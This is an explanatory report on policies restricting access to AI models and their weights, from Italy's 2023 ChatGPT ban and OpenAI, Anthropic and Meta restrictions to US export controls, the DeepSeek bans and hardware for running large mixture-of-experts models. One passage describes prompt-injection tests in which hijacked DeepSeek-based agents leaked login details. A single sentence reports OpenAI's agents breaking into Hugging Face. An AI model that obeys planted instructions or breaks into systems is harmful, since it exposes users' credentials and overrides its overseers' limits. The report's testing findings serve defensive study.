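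Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced this paper with a study of more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They measured how Italians' activity changed from the four working days before the ban to the four after it, then subtracted the change in the other three countries. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

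They found no significant change in overall output, but Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%.

Less experienced programmers seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code with errors they struggled to spot, but accept that it might just have distracted them. After they corrected for running many tests, the rise in accepted changes remained significant at the 5% level, but the rise in activity and the fall in closed issues did not.

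The study has other weaknesses. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which must include some experienced programmers who joined late. They did not know who had used ChatGPT before the ban. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, kept working during the ban. The models of 2023 were much worse at programming than current ones, so a similar ban today could have a very different effect.

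To see whether Italians tried to get round the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky collected daily figures from 25 EU countries and used the other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. On Google's relative scale of search interest, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points above the estimate on the first working day and 21 points above it on average over the week. The number of people using the ordinary entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, hardly changed, but use of its unlisted entry points rose by about 9%.

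Both measures suggest that determined users found a way back within days, but neither shows who reached ChatGPT, and a search for a VPN does not prove that the person installed one. Employees probably had more trouble because, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their computers. This could explain why the first study found an effect only among people with an affiliation, though that result rests on few releases. Nobody has counted the casual users who did not look for a workaround and went without ChatGPT for four weeks.

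### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for a month, but OpenAI never officially offered it in China, Russia or Iran. At first, people needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. China's government also told the country's technology companies not to provide access to ChatGPT.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT in preprints (papers posted online before formal publication). They used about 234,000 from biology and medicine, and 106,000 from a server that mostly covers computing, mathematics and physics. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts from before its release, then trained software to tell the originals from the polished versions. In tests on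 other abstracts, including 70 from papers whose authors had declared that they used AI, the software was more accurate than the commercial detectors GPTZero and ZeroGPT.

By August 2023 the software flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. China's first major legal chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, did not open to the general public until the end of that month.

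The researchers also estimated the gap between the two groups of countries, adjusting for subject and date. They separately analyzed the period up to 5 February 2023, when ChatGPT was the only well-known public chatbot of its kind.

| | Biology and medicine | Computing, mathematics and physics |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before ChatGPT existed, countries with access | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Flagged before ChatGPT existed, countries without access | 2.4% | 2.8% |
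| Gap, 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023 | 0.0 points | −2.1 points (not significant) |
| Gap, 30 November 2022 to March 2024 | +7.9 points | +2.2 points |

A positive gap means that scientists in countries without access used ChatGPT more. The first two rows probably show false alarms, which are too similar in the two groups to explain the later difference.

The results for the first two months are weak evidence either way. The software flagged only about 3% of biomedical abstracts at the time, barely above its usual false-alarm rate, so it could have missed a large difference in real use. The results for the whole period are more precise, but they include seven months in which Chinese scientists could legally use Ernie Bot. The software identifies a style of writing and cannot prove which model produced it. Some authors may have used another chatbot or paid an editing service that used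 one.

Differences in demand are harder to rule out, because over 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, where scientists have a strong reason to want help with English. If they wanted ChatGPT three times as much as Americans did, a block could have prevented a third of their use and still left them ahead. Bao and colleagues tried to address this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They found no significant difference in the early period, but over the whole period use was 2.2 points higher in the countries without access. This makes demand less likely to explain everything, though Chinese and South Korean scientists may differ in other relevant ways, such as pressure to publish.

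Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. Their evidence shows that use was no lower in restricted countries than elsewhere, but it cannot show how much higher it would have been without the restrictions. A small trade in accounts and intermediary services developed soon after ChatGPT's launch, and scientists trying to publish in English had more reason than most people to pay for them. Bao and colleagues warn that workers in other fields may be less motivated. People in China who were only curious about ChatGPT may well have given up trying to use it.

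### OpenAI's API cut-off in China

OpenAI's geoblock on China was incomplete for its first year and a half. Its website turned away visitors with Chinese internet addresses, but programmers in China could often still use the API, according to ChinaTalk's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. In June 2024 OpenAI told users by email that from 9 July it would block API traffic from anywhere outside its list of 188 supported countries and regions, which left out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao (Yicai Global, *US OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*). Russia, Iran and North Korea were also missing from the list, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

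OpenAI's block on access in China mattered most to developers who had built tools on its models, as GZERO Media explained in *OpenAI blocks access in China*. People there who only wanted to chat had never had official access.

OpenAI's models were still available in China through Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, which operates there through a joint venture. OpenAI's cut-off did not apply to Azure's customers in China, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*. A few months later, Microsoft ended access for individuals in mainland China, citing "local regulatory requirements", but kept it for businesses. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* described Azure as the only legitimate route that individuals had left.

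Restrictions usually constrain firms with compliance departments the most, but after the July cut-off a Chinese company with an Azure contract could still legally use OpenAI's models, while a student or freelance programmer could not. If OpenAI wanted to keep its models from capable Chinese organisations, the cut-off was a poor way to do it. OpenAI may have had a narrower purpose, such as avoiding legal trouble over customers it had never agreed to serve, but it did not publicly give a specific reason.

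### Anthropic's rule on ownership

A geoblock that checks where a request comes from does not stop a Chinese company from using a chatbot through its office in Singapore. Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in China, but in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) it said that Chinese companies still used its models through subsidiaries in other countries. It therefore barred any organisation controlled by a company from an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates, including any that such companies own more than 50% of, directly or through other firms.

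Anthropic's two main reasons were that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that those companies could use Claude to improve their own models, for instance through distillation.

Anthropic's test of ownership seems to have been new. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the policy as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, which isn't quite right, because OpenAI's cut-off came more than a year earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms the policy might affect.

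The rule is easiest to enforce against companies like these, whose ownership is public, whose lawyers read the terms of service, and which have other business in the United States to protect. A small company with a hidden owner is much harder to catch, because an internet address and a payment card reveal little about who controls a customer. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would check ownership or how many customers it expected to lose. The rule probably stopped official corporate use at large Chinese groups, but it is much less clear whether it stopped a team determined to copy Claude's abilities and willing to hide its identity.

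### Meta's European exclusion

Meta tried to restrict downloadable models by location. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2, including its first multimodal Llama models, which can process images as well as text. Its terms denied a licence for these models to people living in the European Union and to companies with their principal place of business there. Durner quoted the clause in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* and noted that the models' Hugging Face pages also blocked downloads from the EU. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributed the exclusion to concerns about complying with the GDPR, which the Garante had used against OpenAI.

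The terms for Llama 3.3 repeated the clause. This puzzled at least one user, ptrdvn, because the model he wanted to use handled only text. Meta confirmed that it did when he asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*. ScanCode LicenseDB's copy of the Llama 4 policy also contains the clause.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how the exclusion works. An American company can have its engineers in Berlin build a product with the models and can sell that product across Europe. A German company cannot build the same product, but its American subsidiary can if nobody at the German parent takes part. The American company's Berlin engineers may use the models for that job but not for hobby projects at home.

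The exclusion therefore did little to keep Europeans from using the models through other companies' products, but it did limit which businesses could develop with them. A European company with a legal department would probably avoid them, since unlicensed use would expose it to a claim from Meta and worry its customers and investors. The block on Hugging Face may also have put off casual users. As with any downloadable model, the licence could not stop determined users from running a copy, and there seem to be no published figures on how many Europeans did so.

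### Demand for downloadable models

People who lose access to a hosted chatbot have a reason to try one they can download and keep. Italy would have been a good place to test whether they do, because the downloadable chatbot GPT4All had appeared only days before OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. But Kreitmeir and Raschky measured programming, VPN searches and Tor use, not model downloads. Their results suggest that many Italians looked for a way back to ChatGPT, which was easier to use and much better than anything that ran on a laptop at the time.

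The best-documented response to OpenAI's cut-off in China was competition among hosted services for its customers. According to TechStory, Baidu offered to move them to its Ernie 3.5 model, and the younger companies Moonshot and Zhipu also planned to take them on. These offers don't show how many customers accepted. Programmers could switch from one API to another with few changes, whereas running a large model themselves would have meant buying or renting chips.

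Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) linked the absence of American chatbots to the growth of Chinese ones. The link is plausible because Chinese developers faced less foreign competition at home, and several later published their weights. But China's own rules also kept American chatbots out, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions cannot fully explain that growth. Chinese companies had other reasons to publish weights, such as attracting programmers abroad who might not trust a service hosted in China.

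A convincing study would need daily downloads by country before and after a block, and the same figures for similar countries that had no block. Nobody appears to have published such a study for any of these cases. Even with that data, it would be hard to separate people who switched because of the block from people who would have tried a downloadable model anyway, especially in 2023, when interest in these models was growing every week.

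Meta's exclusion could instead have reduced European demand for one family of downloadable models. A European company that wanted to process images could choose another developer's open-weight model or pay for a hosted one. It is also unknown which option companies chose more often.

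## Weight controls and the DeepSeek bans, 2023–2025

In 2023 the US government began to study whether to restrict model weights as well as chips, and the officials in charge advised it to wait. An export rule issued in January 2025 covered only unpublished weights, and the government dropped it before companies had to comply. A week after the rule appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model close to the best American ones at mathematics and programming. Within weeks, several governments restricted DeepSeek's app, its handling of personal data or its use on government machines, but anyone could still download the model.

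### The 2023 executive order and the marginal-risk test

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that put no limit on publishing model weights. In section 4.6, he told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of powerful models whose weights are widely available, and on how to regulate such models. He also required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications).

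The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, carried out the study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It uses the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model meets the definition even if its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. This is sensible for open-weight models because users can undo that training.

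NTIA's request for public comments appeared on 26 February 2024. A day later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for judging the danger. They argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the weights published − risk without them

Suppose 100 groups attempt a crime. Five would succeed using web searches and hosted models, and six would succeed if they also had an open-weight model. The open-weight model's marginal risk is one extra success, even if all six groups used it.

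The procedure has six steps, and Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples.

| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who is behind it | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk that already exists | Attackers have long used automated tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping software; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
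| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Social media companies can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images, and documented harm to victims |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders could respond | They can use the same models to find and fix flaws first | With difficulty, mainly by acting against specialised models and the images themselves |
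| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will use them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The fourth step requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the answer. An open-weight model can give accurate facts about dangerous viruses, but so can the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over web searches. If the baseline is a hosted model instead, the analyst has to check how well its safeguards work before assuming it is safer.

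Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open-weight models increased the risk, but did not claim that the studies were wrong. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked at organisations that publish such models, including Meta and EleutherAI, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

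Marginal risk is useful because it stops people from blaming a model for dangers that existed before it. But it can mislead if each new release is compared with the last one. Ten successive models might each add a small, apparently acceptable risk while the total grows a great deal, so the baseline has to stay fixed long enough to show the accumulated change. The procedure also misses dangers nobody has thought of, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not weigh risks against benefits.

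Kapoor and colleagues reached their conclusion about software flaws in early 2024 and made it conditional on no dramatic shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so an analyst repeating the exercise now would have to redo the fourth step.

### The NTIA report

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report on 30 July 2024. It considered restricting the weights of powerful models, accepting or promoting their release, and a middle course of monitoring them and preparing to act. It chose the middle course. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether restrictions were justified at the time, or to rule them out for the future.

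NTIA recommended that the government monitor models by studying the capabilities of specific ones, supporting research on safeguards, and deciding in advance which findings would call for action. The government could, where appropriate, compel developers to disclose information or submit to audits. If the danger grew, it could restrict access to models or take other steps.

NTIA also wanted the government to measure the capability lag between hosted and open-weight models. If open-weight models have usually caught up in about ten months, and a hosted model shows a dangerous new ability in January, officials would have until roughly November to prepare defences or decide on a restriction. If the lag shrank to two months, they might not have time for either.

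In the report, NTIA raised a serious objection to its own advice. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting weights might arrive only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability, when it could be too late to restrict an open-weight model. NTIA hoped that better monitoring would give earlier warning, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind the study on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the duty to report large training runs.

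NTIA also noted that people are more likely to run very large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where a company can receive a legal takedown notice, than at home. A government trying to limit published models would therefore have more leverage over the biggest ones, at least until hobbyists found ways to fit them on their own machines.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. The control was listed under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 on the government's list of controlled goods and technology.

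Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters would need a licence to send any country the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An exception would let them send the weights without a licence to companies based in 18 close allies, such as Japan, Germany and the UK. Officials would normally refuse licences for most other recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that fewer than five models in the world exceeded the threshold.

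A common rule of thumb shows how high that threshold was:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.5 × 10²³, operations. The threshold was about 180 times higher. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, fell below it, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

BIS also claimed authority over model weights produced abroad if the data centre that trained the model used chips subject to US export law. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, includes a note extending this authority to foreign-made weights that someone has fine-tuned or quantised. Without the note, an exporter might have compressed a model to 4 bits and argued that the result was a different file.

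The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued for controlling weights mainly because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Chips, by contrast, have to be physically shipped. Officials also hoped that slowing the spread of the best weights would give them time to learn what each generation of models could do and to prepare safeguards. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added the commercial aim of ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

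The rule did not restrict API access. A company in Brazil could send questions to the most advanced American model but could not normally obtain its weights.

Companies from the United States and its close allies could store controlled weights in many other countries if the data centre was secure enough. One condition was that any connection fast enough to copy out the whole model within six months could offer access only through a narrow, carefully checked API. For a one-terabyte file, the threshold was about 64 kilobytes a second. A model's large size, which makes it inconvenient to download, would have helped its owner detect or slow a theft.

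### Why published weights were exempt

BIS required no licence for open-weight models, describing this as its general practice and citing the NTIA report. A company that could not send its best model to a customer in Brazil could therefore still have published the same file for anyone to download, including the Chinese army. US export rules have long left published information mostly uncontrolled, and the encryption cases of the 1990s had shown that a licensing system for publications could be hard to defend in court. The conditions for approved data centres repeated the exemption but confined it to "intentional publication", which does not seem to cover a leak.

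Published models also affected the control on unpublished ones. BIS set the limit at 10²⁶ operations, but ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that it would rise with the most advanced published model. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence, since there was little point in restricting it when foreigners could download a better one. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) describes the same exclusion in terms of how powerful the models are.

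This made the rule more reasonable but also easy to weaken, because any developer, including a Chinese one, could lift controls on American models by publishing a stronger one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration argued that the rule would hold back American companies and offend countries outside the favoured group. But National Law Review found in July 2026 that the control on weights was still in the regulations, so officials could have resumed enforcing it without writing a new rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that BIS should have submitted even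 the announcement to Congress as a rule.

### Arguments about control before release

Neither NTIA nor BIS restricted publication, but their documents contain much of the case for doing so. Publishing weights is permanent, whereas a government can lift a restriction when it has better evidence. A delay is worthwhile if

p × H > B

where p is the chance that the delay prevents a serious harm, H is the size of that harm and B is the benefit people lose while they wait. A very large H can justify a delay even if p is small. If the harm were a thousand times as costly as the delay, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough to break even.

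B may also be modest if people can use the model through an API in the meantime. This was part of BIS's reasoning for the Diffusion Rule, which it designed to limit copies of the weights but not use of the models. A delay also gives testers time to find dangerous abilities and software companies time to fix flaws that a model has revealed.

Opponents of control think this reasoning overestimates p and underestimates B. An API cannot replace weights for a hospital that must keep its records on site, or for a researcher who needs to examine or change the model's internal workings. Safety research depends partly on weights that outsiders can study. Kapoor and colleagues also count competition among the benefits, since a small company can adapt a published model without paying the millions of dollars needed to train one.

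The value of p also depends on other developers. Josep Bori, an analyst at GlobalData, told Verdict in 2024 that controls on closed American models might achieve little because the industry was moving towards open ones. He said it already felt too late to contain the technology. If a foreign company will publish an equally capable model next month, holding back an American one delays access to that capability by a month at most.

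A licence requirement for all large models would therefore have been hard to justify in 2024, when open-weight models trailed the best closed ones and evidence of serious marginal risk was thin. Restricting a model is much easier to justify if it has a dangerous ability that no public model has. The developer usually knows about the ability first, so such a restriction would need mandatory testing before release. NTIA's recommendations on audits could have led to such testing, but the government had not built a system for it when R1 came out.

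### DeepSeek-R1 as a test

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day that Trump revoked Biden's order. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it scored close to o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. Within a week, DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's download chart in the United States.

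The full R1 model has 671 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary computer, although hobbyists soon ran compressed versions at home. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. The smallest ran easily on a laptop.

R1 exposed a weakness in the Diffusion Rule's threshold. DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The further training that produced R1 took little computation by comparison. If an American company had made R1 and kept the weights unpublished, it could have sent them abroad without triggering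 the new control.

OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs for distillation. If so, the control on weights would not have prevented it, because distillation requires only access to a model's answers, and BIS had put no new limits on API access.

By publishing R1, DeepSeek made any American limit on weights of that quality pointless, but this doesn't show that all export controls had failed. DeepSeek reported using Nvidia's H800 chips, which were made for China to comply with American limits, and nobody knows what it could have built with an unrestricted supply of chips.

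### What governments restricted

The governments that acted against DeepSeek in 2025 used powers they already had over personal data, app stores and their own equipment.

| Place and date (2025) | Measure | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 30 January | The data protection authority, the Garante, ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing Italians' data | A data flow |
| Taiwan, 31 January | The digital ministry told government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek | Official use |
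| Texas, 31 January; New York, 10 February; Virginia, 11 February | Governors banned the app from state devices | Government devices |
| Australia, 4 February | The Home Affairs Department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products and block its services | Government systems and devices |
| South Korea, 15 February to 28 April | DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app at the privacy regulator's request | An app |
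| Germany, 27 June | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | An app and its data flow |

The Garante had asked DeepSeek what data it collected, where it stored the data and whether it used them for training. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores a day before the order. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, an answer the Garante found wholly inadequate. The regulator had much less leverage over a Chinese company that disputed its jurisdiction than over OpenAI in 2023.

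South Korea got further with DeepSeek by suspending new downloads of its app. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and appointed a local representative. The regulator found that the app had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano Engine, a company owned by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had stopped these transfers in April, and it revised its privacy policy before downloads resumed. People who already had the app could use it throughout, and the website stayed open. The suspension probably did little to reduce use among committed users, but it led DeepSeek to make the changes the regulator wanted within ten weeks.

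In Germany the commissioner, Meike Kamp, had asked DeepSeek in May to bring its data transfers to China into line with European law or withdraw the app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google under a procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act that obliges companies to consider reports of illegal content. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it. Her report did not cover Hugging Face, where Germans could download R1's weights.

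The bans on government devices were the easiest to carry out because each government controlled the equipment. Australia's order was broad enough that a copy of the weights on a federal laptop would probably have counted as a DeepSeek product, but a civil servant could still run R1 on a home computer.

American cloud companies meanwhile offered DeepSeek's R1 model to their customers. Microsoft added it to Azure on 29 January, two days before the governor of Texas banned DeepSeek's app, and Amazon followed on 30 January. In May 2025, while Microsoft was hosting DeepSeek's model on its own machines, its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the company did not let employees use the app because of concerns about data going to China and about propaganda.

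A governor can keep state records off Chinese servers without preventing anyone from downloading R1, so it would be unfair to call the bans failures just because the weights stayed available. The bans would look much weaker as an attempt to keep Chinese AI out of a country, but few of the officials involved claimed to be doing that.

### The app and a local copy

DeepSeek stated in its early 2025 privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, including prompts, uploaded files, IP addresses and typing rhythms. Because of China's intelligence laws, European regulators doubted that this data had the protection European law requires.

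DeepSeek also had ordinary security problems. On 29 January 2025 the security company Wiz reported finding a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with over a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. A week later another company, NowSecure, found that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data without encryption.

A copy of R1 running on a user's own computer creates none of these data flows and works without an internet connection. When a company such as Microsoft hosts R1, prompts go to that company, under its own privacy terms, rather than to DeepSeek.

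| How a person uses R1 | Who can receive the prompts | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek and companies it shares data with | Storage in China, further transfers, security failures |
| A copy hosted by another company | That company | Its own data practices and security |
| A copy on the user's computer | Nobody, unless other software sends them | Unsafe software or connected tools |

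A local copy still carries some risk. The program that runs the weights can contain a fault or send data to its maker, and some model pages include scripts that run on the user's machine. The risk grows if the model acts as an agent that reads email or web pages and uses other programs, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the model may obey. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested downloaded DeepSeek models in September 2025. It found that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions, and that some hijacked agents gave away login details in simulated tests. Running the model on a different computer would not fix this weakness, because it came from the model's own behavior.

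Downloaded copies of R1 also keep some of its political censorship, because DeepSeek trained the model to avoid or slant subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version it had fine-tuned to answer such questions. Users of DeepSeek's app were still limited to the answers DeepSeek allowed.

A privacy argument for banning the app therefore does not apply to the weights. A government would need a different reason to ban the weights, such as insecure behaviour, propaganda or help with weapons, along with evidence of marginal risk.

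### The Hawley bill and the No Adversarial AI Act

US Senator Josh Hawley, who had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak in 2023, proposed to go much further. On 29 January 2025 he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would have banned the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. The bill did not name DeepSeek, but downloading R1 from a Chinese server would very likely have counted as an import. Anyone who did so wilfully could have faced up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, under penalties borrowed from export-control law.

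Americans mostly downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, an American company. Once a copy was on a server in the United States, lawfully or not, downloading it from there would much less clearly have been an import. To reach those copies, prosecutors would have needed a broad reading of "import", or Congress would have had to ban possession and domestic distribution as well. Investigators would also have had trouble detecting a model that ran offline on a home computer.

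The bill would also have banned exports of American AI technology to China and joint research with Chinese organisations. Read broadly, the export ban could have covered an American company that published weights for anyone to download, which BIS had chosen not to restrict two weeks earlier. A ban on receiving foreign files could also have faced a constitutional challenge. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. It is unclear whether judges would treat weights like printed material.

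The Senate sent Hawley's bill to a committee, and it went no further in 2025.

The No Adversarial AI Act had a narrower purpose and support from both parties. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House committee on competition with China, introduced it in June 2025 with a companion bill in the Senate. A federal council would have kept a public list of AI developed by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill would have barred federal agencies from buying or using anything on the list, except for purposes such as research, testing and counter-terrorism. Companies could have asked the council to remove a product by showing that it did not belong on the list.

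This bill went further than a ban on the app, because it could have kept R1's weights off federal computers even when an American company hosted them. It would not have applied to private citizens, or to companies in work unconnected with the government. Neither chamber had passed it by the end of 2025. But that December, Congress put a similar restriction in the annual defence act, which required the Defense Department to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek.

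### Private possession of published weights

No US state appears to have prohibited private possession of published model weights by the end of 2025. The state orders against DeepSeek covered government devices and networks. A Texas official barred from installing the app on a work phone could still lawfully run R1 on a personal computer, as could any other resident. The foreign governments that acted against DeepSeek also did not restrict private copies, and no other national ban on keeping a general-purpose open-weight model seems to exist.

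The nearest comparison is a British proposal of February 2025 to make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess an AI tool made or adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse. The proposal defines the tool by its purpose, so possessing an ordinary image model would remain legal. Police could enforce it when they searched a suspect's computer for other reasons, as they already do with illegal images. This approach would be much harder to apply to R1, because the file a criminal might misuse is the same one Microsoft offers to businesses.

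## Trillion-parameter models on desks and rented servers, 2025–2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone could download it, but the file was about three times the size of the best-equipped Mac's memory, so most people could not run it at home. Smaller open-weight models ran well on a single graphics card, and by October an ordinary desktop computer could run one with about 763 billion parameters, though slowly. Hardware now limits the use of published weights to a degree that depends on the model and on how long the user will wait.

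### How a mixture-of-experts model works

LLaMA was a dense model, meaning that a computer needed every weight for every token. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and picks a few of them. The layer then computes

output = S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

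where x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, E₁ to Eₖ are the chosen experts, and the g values reflect their scores. S stands for any shared experts, which process every token.

The other experts are idle for that token, but the router chooses again for every token in every layer, so the computer has to keep all the experts in memory. If a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model each take up 100 GB, they need the same amount of memory, even if the second uses only 4 GB of its weights per token. On a machine that reads 100 GB a second, the dense model can generate at most one token a second and the mixture-of-experts model at most 25.

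Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, points out that a mixture-of-experts model outperforms a dense model with the same number of active parameters (those it uses for one token) but does worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. This trade-off suits a company with plenty of memory and many customers. Someone with one graphics card is usually short of memory, so a small dense model may suit them better.

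### Kimi K3's size

Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain 896 experts each. The router picks 16 experts for each token, and two shared experts always run, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The model uses 104 billion of its parameters per token, or about 4%.

Moonshot published the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, which comes to 4.25 bits per weight including the scales. The usual formulas then give:

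whole model: 2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 bits = about 1,490 GB

read for each token: 104 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 bits = about 55 GB

Hobbyists can't shrink Kimi K3 as much as they shrank LLaMA in 2023, because Moonshot has already quantised it. The company did this during the last stages of training, so that the weights could adapt to the rounding.

Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, lists the file at 1,560.94 GB, somewhat larger than the formula predicts. The likely reason is that only the experts are stored at 4.25 bits per weight. The dimensions on the model card suggest that each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, or 33 million weights in total. Across 92 layers, the experts have 2.72 trillion weights, which take up 1,446 GB at 4.25 bits each. That leaves about 114 GB for the rest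 of the model. mlx-community's *Kimi-K3 MLX*, the page for a compressed version, gives a more exact total of 2.78 trillion weights, so the rest is about 57 billion weights at 2 bytes each.

If this is right, Moonshot put only the experts in the 4-bit format and kept 16 bits for the parts that every token uses. A computer running the published file would then have to read about 135 GB per token. The 55 GB in most published estimates is a minimum, and speeds calculated from it are upper limits.

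### Kimi K3 on a desk

Apple's Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip can have up to 512 GB of memory and reads 1.2 TB a second. With enough memory to hold Kimi K3, it could generate up to about 22 tokens a second (1,200 GB a second ÷ 55 GB per token). To fit the model into 512 GB, the owner has to store the weights with even fewer bits or prune the model by deleting some of its experts.

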